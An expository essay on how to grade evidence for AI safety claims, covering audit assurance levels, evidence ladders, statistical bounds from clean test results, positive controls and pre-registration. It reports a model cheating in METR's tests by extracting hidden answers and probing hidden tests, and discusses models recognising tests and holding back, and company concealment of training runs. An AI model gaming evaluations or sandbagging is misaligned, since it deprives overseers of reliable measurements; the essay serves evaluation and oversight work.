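Published records contain little about what a company does in private. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors inspect the companies that build the most capable models and report one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) with each audit. The level indicates how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether or not it is favourable.

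| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through an API (a connection for sending it requests) and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the model's internals, plus logs, safety documents and staff | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
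| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

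The auditor relies less on the company's word at each higher level. An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says, and might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model under test is the one users get. This auditor could confirm that the company's capability results are reproducible and that the company followed its own release procedure. AAL-3 supports conclusions about the company as a whole, for instance that it has carried out no secret training runs above an agreed size.

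Brundage and colleagues emphasise the whole company because of what they call abstraction errors, in which someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. An audit could correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company's staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The company could also loosen a filter or give the chatbot a new tool a week after the auditors leave. The auditors' finding would still be true of the system they examined, but a regulator who relied on it would misjudge the risk.

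Auditors had carried out early pilots at AAL-1 by January 2026. At that time, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

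The pilots show that auditors can do the work at AAL-1, but not that a higher level produces more accurate conclusions. The lists of what each level can detect are expert judgements. Researchers could test these lists by planting known faults in a system and its records, then giving one team AAL-1 access and another AAL-2 access. If the second team found no more of the planted faults than the first, the extra cost of AAL-2 would be hard to justify.

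### Grades based on how realistic the test is

*The Evidence Ladder* (2025) proposes five levels of evidence for AI systems that score, sort or advise people in areas such as welfare, policing and employment. It argues that people often have to show that such a system harmed them, while its seller rarely has to show that it works.

| Level | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The creators' own tests on selected data, and success stories | Whether the system works for real people in varied conditions |
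| 2 | Simulations and checks against past cases | Long-term behaviour, side effects and how users adapt |
| 3 | Independent audit or peer review | How the system behaves inside real institutions |
| 4 | A monitored field trial that the operator can reverse | Whether the results hold in other places, times and communities |
| 5 | Certification by a regulator or standards body, with continuing review | "Not applicable" |

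The required evidence level rises with the stakes. Product recommendations that users can ignore need only level 1 or 2, while a system that decides who gets welfare needs a field trial followed by certification. In an example about hiring, outside auditors first test a screening tool on data its developers have never seen and compare its errors between groups of applicants. The employer then tries the tool in two business units for six months. If the selection rate for any group stays below an agreed limit for two weeks running, the employer pauses the tool and investigates.

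The ladder is easy to explain, but its levels mix who did the testing, where they did it and whether an authority approved the result. If an employer ran a careful field trial without an independent audit, it isn't clear whether the evidence would belong at level 4 or level 2. The last entry in the table is also too generous, because a certified system can still fail in ways no reviewer thought to look for.

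The ladder is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. Nobody could responsibly release a model as a trial to see whether its users build a biological weapon, and six months without an incident would provide little evidence about the risk. The author calls the ladder a practical scaffold rather than a protocol for any particular field, and presents no test of whether it improves decisions.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, offer a shorter ladder for AI models that write or check software:

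- **E1, demonstration:** selected examples, which show only that something is feasible.
- **E2, controlled benchmark:** fixed data, repeated runs and a comparison with other systems. This supports claims about which system does better on that benchmark.
- **E3, real projects:** whole software projects with tests or attacks that actually run. This supports claims about the sampled projects.
- **E4, operational use:** real users over a long period, with records of costs and incidents. This supports claims about usefulness and risk in that setting.

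Lin and colleagues warn that the levels are not interchangeable. A large benchmark may compare two models more precisely than a small deployment can, even though the deployment provides better evidence about real use. An official who always preferred the higher level, such as E4 over E2, would therefore sometimes choose the weaker support for a claim. Lin and colleagues also grade an agent's authority on a separate scale, from reading code to changing shared systems, because evidence that justifies the first doesn't justify the second. They apply the evidence levels to their own survey's conclusions, but leave measuring agreement between human reviewers to later work.

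### Grades for the strength of each check

Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, separate how good a safeguard seems from how anyone knows. They assess released versions of AI agents on 40 points, such as whether the agent can keep running without limit. Each point gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and, separately, an evidence level:

| Evidence level | Source of the evidence |
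|---|---|
| E0 | The assessors could not tell |
| E1 | Documentation |
| E2 | Code or configuration |
| E3 | The developer's own test runs, checked for integrity |
| E4 | A published set of tests that anyone can rerun |
| E5a | Tests in the assessor's own environment |
| E5b | Tests by someone independent of both the developer and the assessor |

The two are then combined into an overall score, which helps to place the agent on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes". Each rating is divided by 3 and multiplied by a credit for the evidence, usually 0.5 for documentation and 0.7 for code, rising to 1 for the strongest tests. A safeguard rated strong from documentation alone gets 3/3 × 0.5 = 0.5, while one rated adequate from code gets 2/3 × 0.7, or about 0.47. The documented safeguard scores slightly higher, even though nobody has confirmed that the developer built it.

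Naik and colleagues limit such effects with gates, which are minimum requirements that a high score elsewhere cannot offset. For instance, an agent cannot earn more than two stripes until it has demonstrated its main safety behaviours in test runs.

In a trial of the method, AI models judged 30 publicly available agents using only code and documentation. Seventeen agents received a level of one stripe and one received two stripes. The other 12 were undecided because the judges had not seen the necessary files. Levels stayed the same in 27 of 30 cases when judges reassessed the same evidence, but in only 11 of 22 when the selection of evidence changed.

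That last result matters for any regulator who grades material that a company has chosen. Graders can be very consistent on a given file and still reach a different answer when it contains different documents. The authors revised their rules after seeing the first results and have not validated the levels. They say nobody should use the levels to accept an agent for deployment or to show compliance with the law.

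### One result graded under three schemes

The proposals use similar words, such as "level", "tier" and "assurance", for quite different things.

| Scheme | What it grades | Form | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure tiers | Who can examine the evidence | Three tiers | None; pilot proposed |
| AI Assurance Levels | How much an auditor can see and verify | Four levels | Early pilots at the lowest level |
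| Evaluation Cards | Documentation and source of published results | Four signals, no overall grade | In use on public results; study of users planned |
| Evidence Ladder | Mainly the realism of the setting | Five levels | None |
| E1 to E4 | Realism of software tests | Four levels | None |
| AgentStripes evidence levels | Strength of the check behind each rating | Seven levels | Repeatability measured on 30 agents |

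Suppose a nonprofit tests a new model's hacking ability before release. For three weeks it has API access to several versions, with and without safety filters, and the developer provides a few internal documents. The nonprofit sets 300 tasks based on software flaws that were fixed long ago, and the model completes none. The tasks are safe to share, so after the release the nonprofit publishes them with its code, its scoring rules and the exact model version. The developer announces that the model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

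This evidence gets the highest of the three disclosure grades, public, because anyone can rerun the test. As an audit, it is only AAL-1, the lowest of four levels, because the nonprofit had little access to the company and had to trust most of what the company said. It reaches level 3 of 5 on the Evidence Ladder because outsiders tested the model but nobody has observed it in use.

Under these grades, a regulator would also treat the developer's announcement differently. With a suitable scope statement, a claim in the public tier can have full ordinary support. AAL-1 supports only the narrower conclusion that three weeks of testing found no sign of the ability, and Brundage and colleagues warn that such an audit can miss abilities that need skilled elicitation. An official who knew only that the evidence was "top tier" would be more reassured than the test justifies.

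Better evidence can raise one grade and lower another. Suppose the nonprofit spends another four months at the company, interviews its staff and reruns its secret hacking tests. The audit might now reach AAL-2, but a claim that relies on the secret tests would belong in the controlled tier, one step below the original claim, because the tests are too dangerous to publish.

None of the three grades depends on the number of tasks. The result would have received the same grades with 30 tasks instead of 300, although it would have been much weaker evidence that the model rarely succeeds.

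### A single ladder or a profile of separate criteria

A single ladder is easy to write into law, and it lets companies find out in advance what evidence they need and courts check whether an official followed the rule. A profile, which reports each criterion separately, requires more judgment from officials, who must decide, for example, whether an independent test makes up for a small sample. Two officials could reasonably disagree, and a company could advertise only the criterion on which it does best.

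A ladder needs a fixed order, but evidence about AI systems doesn't have a natural one. Four criteria with three levels each can combine in 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 ways, which a five-level ladder has to reduce to five grades. Whoever designs the ladder must decide, for example, whether a public laboratory test ranks above a confidential field trial, and the right order may depend on the claim.

Averaging the criteria doesn't solve the problem. Consider two evaluations, each scored from 0 to 3:

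| | Sample size | Plan fixed in advance | Independent replication | Test matches claim | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Evaluation B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Evaluation A is large and well run and has the higher average, but it tests the wrong thing. Lin and colleagues make the same point about software. If half of the programs an agent writes work but are insecure, and the other half are secure but don't work, the agent scores 50% on both function and security, and so 50% on average, even though none of its programs is fit to use. They recommend counting the tasks on which a single program passes both the functional and security checks, and also reporting the two scores separately.

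A regulator could get much of the simplicity of a ladder by setting a minimum for each criterion. A rule that requires "at least 2 on all four" is about as short as one that requires level 3, and it would reject evaluation A. The gates in AgentStripes work this way. Naik and colleagues also point to an older checklist for machine-learning systems, the ML Test Score, which takes the lowest of its four section scores so that developers can't neglect any section. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) departs less from the single ladder. It uses one hierarchy of evidence for whether a model's behaviour results from its intended design and another for whether its performance carries over to real conditions.

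Minimums also have drawbacks. In the AgentStripes trial, the levels depended on the thresholds, not the scoring weights, and the authors had set those thresholds by their own judgement. A regulator's minimums would probably have a similar influence, so a badly chosen one could repeatedly exclude good evidence or admit poor evidence.

The minimum sample sizes should also depend on the claim. One verified example of a model carrying out a real attack proves that it can, however small the sample, but showing that it almost never does so requires many attempts. Requiring the same minimum for both would keep a regulator from acting on clear proof of danger.

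A single ladder with recorded reasons, as in GRADE, is probably good enough for guidance, because an official who reads the reasons can depart from the grade. Separate minimums seem better for binding rules that require the official to act on the grade alone, because the recorded reasons then can't change the outcome.

In either case, the evaluation report should give, alongside each grade, an example of a stronger claim that the evidence does not support. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, recommends this for scientific work done with AI, to prevent what Li calls "claim drift", in which a stronger, unsupported claim gradually replaces a modest, supported one. Brundage and colleagues similarly list what each kind of audit can miss. In the hacking example, the report would state that the model failed all 300 published tasks, but that this does not show it would fail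 with better tools or when used by a skilled attacker.

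## How much a test of a given size can show

A short calculation shows how much the number of tasks matters in a test like the nonprofit's hacking evaluation. In this section, a failure is any outcome the testers hope not to see, such as a harmful answer or a successful attack, and a clean result is a test with no failures.

### The bound from a test with no failures

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of a large pool of prompts, and testers draw n prompts from it independently. Each answer has a 1 − p chance of being harmless, so the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to 520 prompts is 0.99<sup>520</sup>, or about 0.5%. If p is 0.1%, the chance is 59%.

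If a test of n prompts or tasks finds no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate p is the rate at which that result would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. For 520 prompts, the bound is about 0.57%, or one in 174. For the hacking model, it is 1.0% with 300 tasks and 9.5% with 30.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. When p is small, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> is close to e<sup>−np</sup>, and e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n, or 0.58% for 520 prompts. The shortcut is less accurate for very small tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation methods, reports no false admissions among 20 components and gives the exact upper limit of 13.9%, where the rule of three would give 15%.

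The 95% means that a model with a harm rate above 0.57% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this model's rate is below 0.57%. The bound applies only to the pool that the testers drew from, which may differ from what users send, and it assumes that the scorer catches every harmful answer. If the scorer misses one in five, the bound rises to about 0.72%. At a rate of 0.57%, a service that handles a million such prompts a day would still give about 5,700 harmful answers a day.

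By the calculation in *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing the reliability of trained agents, 45 trials without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. If there is one failure, testers need 77 trials in total. *CORE-RL* suggests saving effort by adding trials only while a pass still looks possible, but testers who do this can't use the ordinary bound, which assumes a fixed number of trials. Suppose they pass a system if it has no failures in 45 trials, and if it has exactly one, they continue to 77 trials and pass it if there are no more. A system with a true failure rate of 5% would then pass 14.5% of the time, not 10%.

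*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives bounds on the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This chance is useful to know when testers have already found some failures. The bounds stay valid however often testers look at the results.

### How far a clean result should shift a belief

A bound doesn't tell a regulator how much to change their mind. Kaur addresses this by comparing two hypotheses, one that the model has an unacceptable harm rate and the other that it has an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

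Λ = [(1 − p<sub>unsafe</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>safe</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean answers give a Λ of 0.07, so the odds fall about fourteenfold. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the odds fall by less than a quarter, because even an unsafe model would probably have passed.

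Kaur turns these formulas into a "claims ladder", which gives the number of clean, independent trials that each claim requires.

| Claim | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of an unsafe model fall 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Chance of false clearance is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
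| Odds fall 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to support the first three claims at a rate of 1%, but none at lower rates. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which at 0.1% supports only the claim of a twofold shift. Requiring "at least 500 prompts" for a tier would therefore provide plenty of evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones.

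Kaur's work is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company, but the mathematics is elementary and its basis dates from 1983. Anyone can recompute the table from the two formulas, and the figures above are correct. The weak point is that Kaur assumes the harm rates. Few developers publish such rates, and nobody knows how often a given model would help with a biological weapon, so a regulator can't tell from the ladder which column to use. The right column also depends on how strictly the testers score answers.

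Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the most that anyone could feasibly run, which would mean that no feasible test could support any claim in the last column. This limit is also an assumption. Sending 100,000 prompts to a model is fairly cheap, but writing 100,000 that really differ is much harder.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

One failure can be stronger evidence than any number of successes, but this depends on the claim being tested and on how common the harm would be.

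Suppose evaluators check a claim that a model cannot do a task, using a test with a 1% false-positive rate. A reproduced positive result multiplies the odds that the model can do the task by up to 100. A negative result may hardly change those odds, because a model that can do the task only rarely would usually test negative too.

For a claim about a rate, Kaur compares a clean result in 520 trials with exactly one failure. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54 and a clean result multiplies them by 0.77, so the failure is stronger evidence. The two are equally strong at a rate of about 0.13%, and above that the clean result is stronger. At 1%, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, by Kaur's measure.

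This last comparison is easy to misunderstand, because at an unsafe rate of 1%, a single failure also counts in the model's favour. In 520 trials, an unsafe model would produce about five failures and an acceptable one between two and three, so one failure fits the acceptable model better. The odds that the model is unsafe fall about sevenfold after one failure and fourteenfold after none. Kaur notes that a single failure counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%. The unsafe rate must therefore be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a failure to count against the model and still be outweighed by a clean result.

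### One regulator's threshold worked through

How small Λ should be depends on what the regulator believed beforehand and on what the mistakes would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let O<sub>0</sub> be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Release has the lower expected cost if the odds after the test are no higher than 1/L. Since the test multiplies O<sub>0</sub> by Λ, the regulator should require a Λ no higher than

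τ = 1 / (L × O<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model has a harm rate of 0.1%, and otherwise expects an acceptable rate of 0.05%. The prior odds that the model is unsafe are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the regulator judges a wrong release to be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the test must reach a likelihood ratio τ of 1/(50 × 0.25), or 0.08. With no harmful answers, this takes ln 0.08 / ln(0.999/0.9995) trials, which rounds up to 5,048. The odds that the model is unsafe are then 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, or 1 to 50, which the regulator can accept. One harmful answer would raise the total to 6,434 trials.

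The answer changes a lot with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Clean trials required |
|---|---|
| None | 5,048 |
| Prior odds are even | 7,819 |
| Acceptable rate is 0.01% | 2,805 |
| Rates are ten times lower (0.01% and 0.005%) | 50,511 |
| Prior odds are 1 to 50 | 0 |

In the last row, the regulator already believes that the model is safe enough and would release it untested. A developer who can't afford a bigger test therefore has a reason to argue for lower prior odds, and the formula doesn't prevent this. The formula also considers only release and delay, though a regulator might prefer to restrict the model. Its main benefit is probably that it makes regulators state their assumptions. An official who demands 5,000 prompts has to say what harm rate and costs justify that number, and critics can then dispute them.

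### Comparing two models

Developers often claim that a new model is safer than the last one. Showing this takes more prompts than bounding the harm rate of one model. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. Kaur simulated a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% and found that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect it 22.6% of the time and HarmBench, with 400, would detect it 18.7% of the time. On AdvBench, the old model would give about five harmful answers on average and the new one between two and three, and chance variation in such small counts often hides the difference. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which would require about 3,679 prompts for each model.

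None of the eight suites reached 80% at these rates, although half did when the starting rate was 8%. These figures reflect the suites' size, not their quality. Two of the suites don't measure harmful output. XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

Small tests can also produce alarming results by chance. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, first used ten prompts and found that the refusal rate fell by ten percentage points during training. This agreed with earlier reports that such training makes models less safe. The fall disappeared when the researchers used 50 prompts. Even the larger test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, so they concluded that any change was probably smaller than that, not that the training was harmless.

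### Related prompts count for less

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. AdvBench has 520 prompts, but *HarmBench* (2024) counted only 58 distinct behaviours among them, an average of about nine prompts for each. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner similarly complained that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially.Statisticians correct for such overlap with the design effect:

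DEFF = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of related prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. This correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all the prompts in a family always get the same result. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by DEFF.

There seems to be no published value of ρ for AdvBench, but *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports a value of 0.171 for a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, in Google's Gemini models. The test used each of 350 prompts about 25 times, across different models and instructions, and its 8,830 responses were equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones. If AdvBench had the same correlation, its DEFF would be 1 + 8 × 0.171, or 2.37, and its 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 220 independent ones.

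Kaur warns against putting 220 into the formula for a clean result, which would give an upper bound of 1.35%, because the design effect is an approximation for variances and not a count of trials. A beta-binomial model is more suitable because it lets the harm rate differ between families. With 58 families of nine and the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 0.95%. In the worst case, where ρ is 1, AdvBench amounts to 58 trials and the bound is 5%. One clean result can support a bound anywhere from 0.57% to 5%, depending on ρ. None of the nine public disclosures about leading models that Kaur reviewed described how related the trials were.

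The problem isn't always this serious. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated that their 200 queries about dangerous capabilities were equivalent to 162 independent ones, which would widen their margin of error by only 11%. A benchmark also has no single effective size for a regulator to look up, because the effective size depends on the statistic being estimated. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

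A developer can't solve this problem by adding more paraphrases. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that when one item is rated repeatedly, the effective number of independent ratings can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between ratings. By the same formula, at a correlation of 0.171, even a thousand versions of one request count as fewer than six independent requests.

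Repeating a prompt makes the verdict on it more reliable, because models generate text partly at random. A prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in five will pass a single try 80% of the time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) drew 20 answers to each prompt from a small Llama model and found that a single answer gave a different verdict from the majority for about 7.5% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three answers per prompt. The extra answers don't make the test cover more kinds of request.

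### One attempt and many attempts

A dangerous task often has several steps, and an attacker can keep trying. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on such tasks, starting each step from a prepared state. On one task with four steps, both models failed all ten runs at every step.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses those 40 failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it is only 10. The test results are identical in both cases, so before relying on them, a regulator would need to know whether the agent keeps its progress when it fails outside the test.

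Even these figures hold only if the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than from the prepared state, and the test can't check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found step-by-step estimates can be too low. An agent might also skip a step, find another route or learn from its mistakes.

### Why a null result needs a positive control

Broken equipment would also produce a clean result. If the harness gave the hacking model a faulty terminal, the model would fail all 300 tasks whatever its ability. To rule this out, testers need to run the same test on a positive control, which is a model known to have the ability. If that model fails too, the clean result provides little evidence about the new model's ability.

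Kaur builds this into the likelihood ratio by replacing the two harm rates with two elicitation rates. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the procedure brings out the harm in an unsafe model and q<sub>0</sub> the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. After n clean repetitions, Λ = [(1 − q<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>. If q<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, one clean repetition cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts and harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean responses. If both elicitation rates are 0.9, a clean result provides no evidence, because it is equally likely from an unsafe model and an acceptable one. A regulator therefore needs to know q<sub>0</sub> as well as q<sub>1</sub>, and a red team that reports only its success rate omits q<sub>0</sub>.

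A skilled team can learn much more from each trial than it could from a fixed list of prompts, but it must count its trials honestly. If an expert sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

The positive control also needs an adequate sample. If the known-capable model succeeds in all ten campaigns, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% lower bound on q<sub>1</sub> of 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or 74%. A cautious regulator would use that figure, not 100%. The other rate, q<sub>0</sub>, is harder to measure because testers would need a model they already know is acceptable.

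*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes one way to make a control. The researchers trained a model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a weak model's answers when it did not. Someone who knows the password can confirm that the model has the ability, then ask a second team to find it without the password. If the second team fails, its failure to find the same ability in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

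Kaur says that laboratories routinely build reference models suitable for such checks but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how models turn written theories into code, ran no positive control and, unusually, acknowledges that it therefore has no measured limit on how small an effect it could have detected. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests at the time were generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

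A positive control can also give false reassurance. If the new model recognises the test and holds back while the reference model does not, q<sub>1</sub> will be lower for the new model than the control indicates, and the clean result will be weaker evidence than the formula implies. More trials of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

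## What pre-registration adds

The bounds for a clean result assume that testers report every test they run. A developer who runs several tests and publishes only the most favourable result can give an accurate score and still mislead readers. Pre-registration makes this harder. Before anyone knows the results, testers write down what they will test, how they will score it and what will count as passing, then lodge the plan somewhere that records the date.

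### Choosing the best of five set-ups

A test's set-up consists of its prompts, tools and harness. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of exceeding the danger threshold in any one set-up, and the developer tries five independent set-ups. There is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) that the model falls below the threshold in at least one of them, and a developer who is free to choose can report that one. If the developer had to name a single set-up in advance, the model would pass only 20% of the time.

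A low score is also weaker evidence when the developer can choose which result to report. Suppose that in any set-up, an acceptable model scores below the threshold 95% of the time and a dangerous model does so 20% of the time. A low score from a set-up named in advance then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nearly five. If the developer instead reports the lowest of five scores, an acceptable model almost always produces a low one, but a dangerous model does so 67% of the time, so the odds fall by only a third. A regulator who sees one low score in a system card can't tell whether the set-up was named in advance or the score was the lowest of several.

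The developer need not be dishonest, since its staff may sincerely believe that the set-ups with high scores were faulty. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which offers researchers a template, gives the example of someone who tries fifteen prompt variants before settling on one. It describes this as often legitimate but asks researchers to disclose it. With fifteen independent variants, the 67% in the earlier example would become 96%. Real set-ups share a model and often the same tasks, so their results are correlated and the true figure would be lower.

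A developer can still use all five set-ups if it registers how it will combine their results. As before, the table uses an assumed 80% chance that a dangerous model exceeds the threshold in each set-up and a 5% chance that an acceptable model does.

| Score that decides | Dangerous model passes | Acceptable model fails |
|---|---|---|
| One set-up, named in advance | 20% | 5% |
| Majority of the five | 6% | 0.1% |
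| Highest of the five | 0.03% | 23% |
| Lowest of the five | 67% | Almost never |

The highest score suits tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker can also use whichever set-up works best. But it would hold back nearly a quarter of acceptable models, so a regulator might prefer the majority result where releasing an unacceptable model would do less harm.

### What testers need to fix

For the nonprofit's hacking test, a registration might contain the following entries.

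| Item | Example entry | What testers can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model completes fewer than 1% of tasks of this kind | Reword the claim to fit the score |
| Model version | The exact release candidate, with safety filters off | Report whichever version did worst at hacking |
| Tasks | 300 tasks, with the method for choosing them | Drop tasks that the model completed |
| Elicitation effort | A named harness, ten attempts per task, 200 staff hours | Stop trying once the score looks low enough |
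| Scoring rule | An automatic check, human review of disputed cases, and a rule for cheating | Choose the rule that gives the best result |
| Exclusions | Only runs in which the test server failed | Call a success an invalid run |
| Pass threshold | No completed tasks | Move the threshold above the score |
| Stopping rule | Stop after all 300 tasks | Stop early while the count is still zero |

Kaur proposes that red teams also register the kinds of harm they will look for and the harm rates their test is meant to detect. Under the template for AI agents, researchers who use an AI model to score answers register the model's exact version, its instructions and a procedure for cases where it refuses or where scorers disagree.

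Testers should also decide beforehand how to interpret an empty result. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitoring tool that looks for cases where an AI system turns an internal error into plausible but false output. Wu registered the conditions for switching the tool from a silent trial to live use, and then the rules for judging its live performance. The tool raised no alarms in 12 days of live use. Following the registered rules, Wu reported its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined rather than presenting the lack of alarms as a clean record. Only Wu's own team reviewed the plan, so the team had to hold itself to the rules.

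### How much a scoring rule can decide

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on software tasks and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated:

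| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all of them describe the same model behaviour. If a regulator had set a limit of 50 hours, the model would have been below it under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

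METR published all three figures, although it could have followed its standard rule and published only 11.3 hours. It said that none of the three was a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond others at software and research tasks, based on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

A registered scoring rule shows which figure the testers planned to report, but the right figure depends on the claim. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so it makes sense to count the attempt as a failure when the claim is about ordinary software work. But the model has shown some skill at breaking into systems, and the same rule could hide that skill from a regulator when the claim is about dangerous abilities. Testers could reduce this problem by registering a scoring rule for each claim and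 agreeing to call a result inconclusive if other reasonable rules would put it on the opposite side of the threshold.

### Time-stamps, confidential plans and hashes

The simplest way to register a plan is to put it in a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which keeps a dated copy. Researchers who work with code often use a git tag instead, a label attached to one version of their files. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage AI agents do, tagged its plan before running any of the models set aside for the main test. A tag on its own is weaker evidence than a registry entry, because whoever controls the files can move the tag or set a false date.

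Publishing the plan for a secret test could let developers train a model on the tasks, and a plan for a biological test might itself be hazardous. Testers can instead file the plan with a regulator or another trusted body. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, accepts this as an alternative to a public statement. To meet the standard's minimum, developers must state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they pre-registered that interpretation.

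Testers can also publish a cryptographic hash of their plan before the test. The SHA-256 algorithm turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string. The testers later show the file to the regulator, who runs the same algorithm and checks that the strings match. If the plan is short enough to guess, the testers should add random text before hashing it, so that nobody can find it by hashing guesses until one matches. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses SHA-256 to lock its predictions, exact prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts.

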